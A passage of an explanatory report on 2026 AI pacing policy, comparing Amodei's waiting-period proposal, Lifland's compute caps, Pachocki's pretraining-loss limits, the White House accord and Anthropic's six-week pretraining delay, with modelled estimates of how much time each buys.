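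Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers caps on the computing power a company may use for research. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Whether caps are better than Amodei's method depends on whether officials can tell that a model is safe enough. If they can, Amodei's method slows only careless companies. If they can't, companies will compete to write persuasive safety documents, and a cap on computing power would be easier to check. In November, METR and Anthropic were both unsure whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold that Anthropic itself had written, which supports Lifland's position. Lifland would still give the government the power to block models, arguing that this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks.

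In the same essay, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, otherwise a critic, strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The outline goes much further than the laws that companies supported earlier. The FRONTIER Act would let officials suspend a model in an emergency, while a mandatory waiting period would also slow Anthropic's research in ordinary times. But Amodei has written only an outline, and legislators have not yet negotiated the details with Anthropic's lobbyists.

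In November, Pachocki of OpenAI published a graph of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would share a series of limits, defined partly by pretraining loss. Each company would stop at a limit until it had met a set goal for interpreting and overseeing its models. OpenAI had already stopped some training after the Hugging Face attack, for two weeks according to Kahn (2026), but that was a response to a particular failure, while the proposed limits would apply even when nothing had gone wrong.

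Google DeepMind has been less specific. Demis Hassabis said in January that he thought he would support a pause if every other major company joined. Sekhon and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment work at Google, signed the July statement. None of the three explained how a slowdown would work.

### The White House accord

The government responded on September 29, when President Trump and technology executives signed an accord at the White House. Six companies signed it, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants in the meeting.

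Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers of oversight in the accord: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and supervision by the board. All of it is voluntary, or "morally binding" in the phrase used at the time. A company that broke its promise would face no penalty beyond embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

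None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. A director who learned from an audit that a safeguard was missing could ask for a delay, but directors could already do that. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Gan's model gives a reason to expect little from such terms. In the model, a catastrophe was still more likely than not when safety spending was compulsory but speed was not limited, and the accord does not require even that spending.

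The accord could still be useful later. Amodei credited it with encouraging steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry, and any future limit on the pace of development will need people inside the companies who can tell whether their employers are complying. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it does so without limiting pace, companies would have to prove that they had followed their procedures but could develop AI as fast as before.

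### What Anthropic did without waiting

Along with his outline for legislation, Amodei announced what Anthropic was already doing:

- It had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models.
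- It had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.
- It had paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

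The six-week delay was to pretraining, though several headlines treated it as a delay to a release. The difference matters because a company can still use an unreleased model in its own research. Limiting internal use reduces that advantage, and postponing pretraining delays the creation of the stronger model. A week before the essay, an Anthropic spokesperson had mentioned a delay to pretraining without saying how long it was. Amodei gave the length and added that no security incident had prompted it.

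He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a footnote quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), he wrote that smaller-scale research had continued and would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and readers there asked whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the company was using the announcement as cover. METR's team inside Anthropic is a better safeguard than whistleblowing, because it is well placed to learn how the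 company used its chips between November and January. Until an evaluator reports on that, outsiders have only Amodei's word that there was a run to postpone.

The staff transfers are harder to dismiss as ordinary scheduling, because they move people from work that speeds up development to work meant to make it safe, and at least some of the moves have no end date. But if Claude continues to take over research, moving a hundred people will slow the company less than it would have two years ago.

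Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, had already described the weakness of such measures. Commenting on earlier temporary slowdowns, he told Fortune at the start of September that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Anthropic chose the length of its delay and can end it at any time. The 14-day wait is more predictable, but it is an experiment that the company can also drop.

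### How little time the delays buy

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress could accelerate to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. In the median result, delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

A six-week delay can set research back by only a few days because a company does not need its newest model to keep doing research. Staff can still test new methods on small models, improve the training data and refine the models they have, then apply what they learn to the postponed run. The main loss is that, for six weeks, researchers lack the help of a somewhat better assistant. If the new model would have made research 5% faster than the old one does, the company would lose 5% of 42 days, or about two days of research. This calculation is much simpler than Lifland's,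 but it shows why the setback is so much shorter than six weeks.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same AI Futures model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives. The table combines their results with Lifland's medians.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60- to 90-day wait |
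|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that during a wait, research continues with the best model the company may already use, which is only slightly behind the newest. Suppose AI currently doubles the speed of research, and this speed-up doubles every six months. Under a 14-day wait, researchers use models two weeks behind the newest, so they work about 1.9 times as fast as they would without AI, instead of twice as fast. Under a 60-day wait, they work about 1.6 times as fast. Each later model then arrives late, and researchers have to wait again before using it, so the delays add up and the later milestones in the table slip further.

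A fixed wait also has more effect when progress is faster. If the speed-up doubled every two months instead of every six, models 60 days behind the newest would give researchers only half the speed-up that the newest models give. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to stop the reaction from running away. The comparison fits because a 60-day wait would hold back a company in an explosion of progress far more than a slow-moving one.

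Lifland's figures generously assume that the wait begins in January 2027, that companies observe it throughout the acceleration, and that it covers every incremental improvement. But Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. If regulators took that to mean 10% better than the previous model, a company could release five upgrades of 4% each and improve by about 22% in total without ever having to wait. Regulators could close this gap by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a wait.

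The 14-day estimates also don't cover companies that don't wait. Anthropic's trial could slow the company by a few weeks while a rival reached the same milestones on schedule.

All the figures are medians from wide ranges, and since Gould and Bostock used the same model as Lifland, their results are not an independent check. The forecasts behind the model also shifted in three months by more than any delay in the table. In August, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research before 2029. In November, after METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, all the forecasters expected full automation in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down a lot (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

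The comparison between measures is more reliable than the dates, because it depends mostly on research continuing during a delay. Amodei had hoped in September to gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the measures he now proposes would gain less time than that.

Amodei could reply that delaying dangerous capabilities is only part of the benefit. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a model even if those capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise, and a two-week wait gives researchers a chance to study a model before they rely on it. Lifland accepts something close to this, calling the 14-day trial good practice for a longer wait. Amodei and Lifland partly mean different things by pacing. Amodei's September essay required companies to take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, which they could do without any delay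 if safety work went quickly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when AI above a specified level of capability arrives in a country or in the world, and by that definition Anthropic has hardly paced so far.

### What a limit could measure

Any rule about speed needs a measurement that companies cannot easily fake. Pachocki proposed pretraining loss, which is easiest to understand through a related number called perplexity. If a model gives the correct next word an average probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model that averages 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4. (The average is a geometric mean, and models actually predict pieces of words.) A limit would forbid companies from training a model with a perplexity below an agreed number until safety research had caught up.

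Loss is attractive for this purpose because it is a single number and predicts fairly well how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not measure what the model then gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it would need other rules to cover its weaknesses. A company that reached the limit could put its spare computing power into reinforcement learning and keep building more capable models.

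According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki had acknowledged this problem and three others: loss is difficult to compare between companies, a given level of loss doesn't show which dangerous things a model can do, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could cheat. For example, a company could make its model bad at predicting the letter Z, which would keep the measured loss above the limit while leaving the model very capable. They still think such a limit would be better than nothing, and harder to cheat than a rule that requires companies to argue that their models are safe.

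Computing power is the obvious alternative, and lawmakers already use it. California's SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations. But according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that, because better methods have improved recent models more than extra computing power has. Some of the most capable models may therefore already fall below the thresholds. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This makes a limit on the computing power a company uses for research, which Lifland favours, more promising than a limit on the size of each training run.

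In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had earlier suggested tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. It expects these numbers to change if companies coordinate on pace, so they would be useful for checking whether a slowdown was happening. However, a company could reclassify research as something else, as companies do with spending for tax purposes.

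Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve, and within weeks Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's. Companies rarely share this kind of data. The exchange, which OpenAI started this time, is one of the clearer examples of the race to the top.

### China, antitrust law and suspicion of the motive

Opponents of pacing most often point to China. Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 60-day waiting period would fit within that lead, since even the largest delay in the table is about five months. The extra year or two he hoped for in September would use up the entire lead, unless something also slowed the Chinese companies.

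Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking limited cooperation. He supports three bills for this purpose and praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland also considers the U.S. lead over China short, but favors a pause for that reason. Lifland argues that if making superintelligence safe takes many years, the United States cannot gain enough time alone, so it should pause AI research now to show China it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a shared slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

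Each position rests on a guess that is hard to check. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks "very small" without many years of delay. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them. Evan Hubinger's admission in September that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence supports Lifland's doubt. It is weaker evidence about whether China would respond to a pause by negotiating or by catching up.

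Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle to a joint slowdown. US law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, so companies that promised each other to delay their models could look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A law that required every company to wait equally long would solve the problem, because the companies would not need to make an agreement with each other.

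Without such a law, a company is probably safest if it announces its own limit and keeps to it whatever its rivals do. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal roughly this way, with each company adopting the limits individually. But a company in a race is least likely to make an unconditional promise. The pledge that protesters wanted from Hassabis, to stop if everyone else stops, is much less risky for a company to make but looks more like an agreement between competitors. Antitrust law therefore hinders the promises that would help most in a stag hunt. It does not prevent any company from slowing down alone, as Anthropic's delay shows.

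Critics also suspect Anthropic's motives. In August David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. The timing of the November announcement raised more suspicion. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier and rose about 7% when the market opened after the essay appeared. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much, although the rise may have had little to do with the delay, because a rumour was also going around that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption.

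The proposed waiting period would be a poor way to protect Anthropic, which is at or near the front. It would apply to models well beyond what companies already have, so it would delay the leader most, and a company catching up might not have to wait at all. A law requiring expensive audits of every small competitor would serve Anthropic's interests better.

Many people who worry about AI are unhappy with Anthropic for a different reason. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Mowshowitz thinks that the standards Anthropic considers the top are still "woefully inadequate", and that raising standards this way is therefore not worth speeding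 up the race. He also doubts one of Amodei's favourite pieces of evidence, the recruits who cite a responsible practice as their reason for joining. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, and a rival that hears this praise may overestimate how much the practice matters to applicants.
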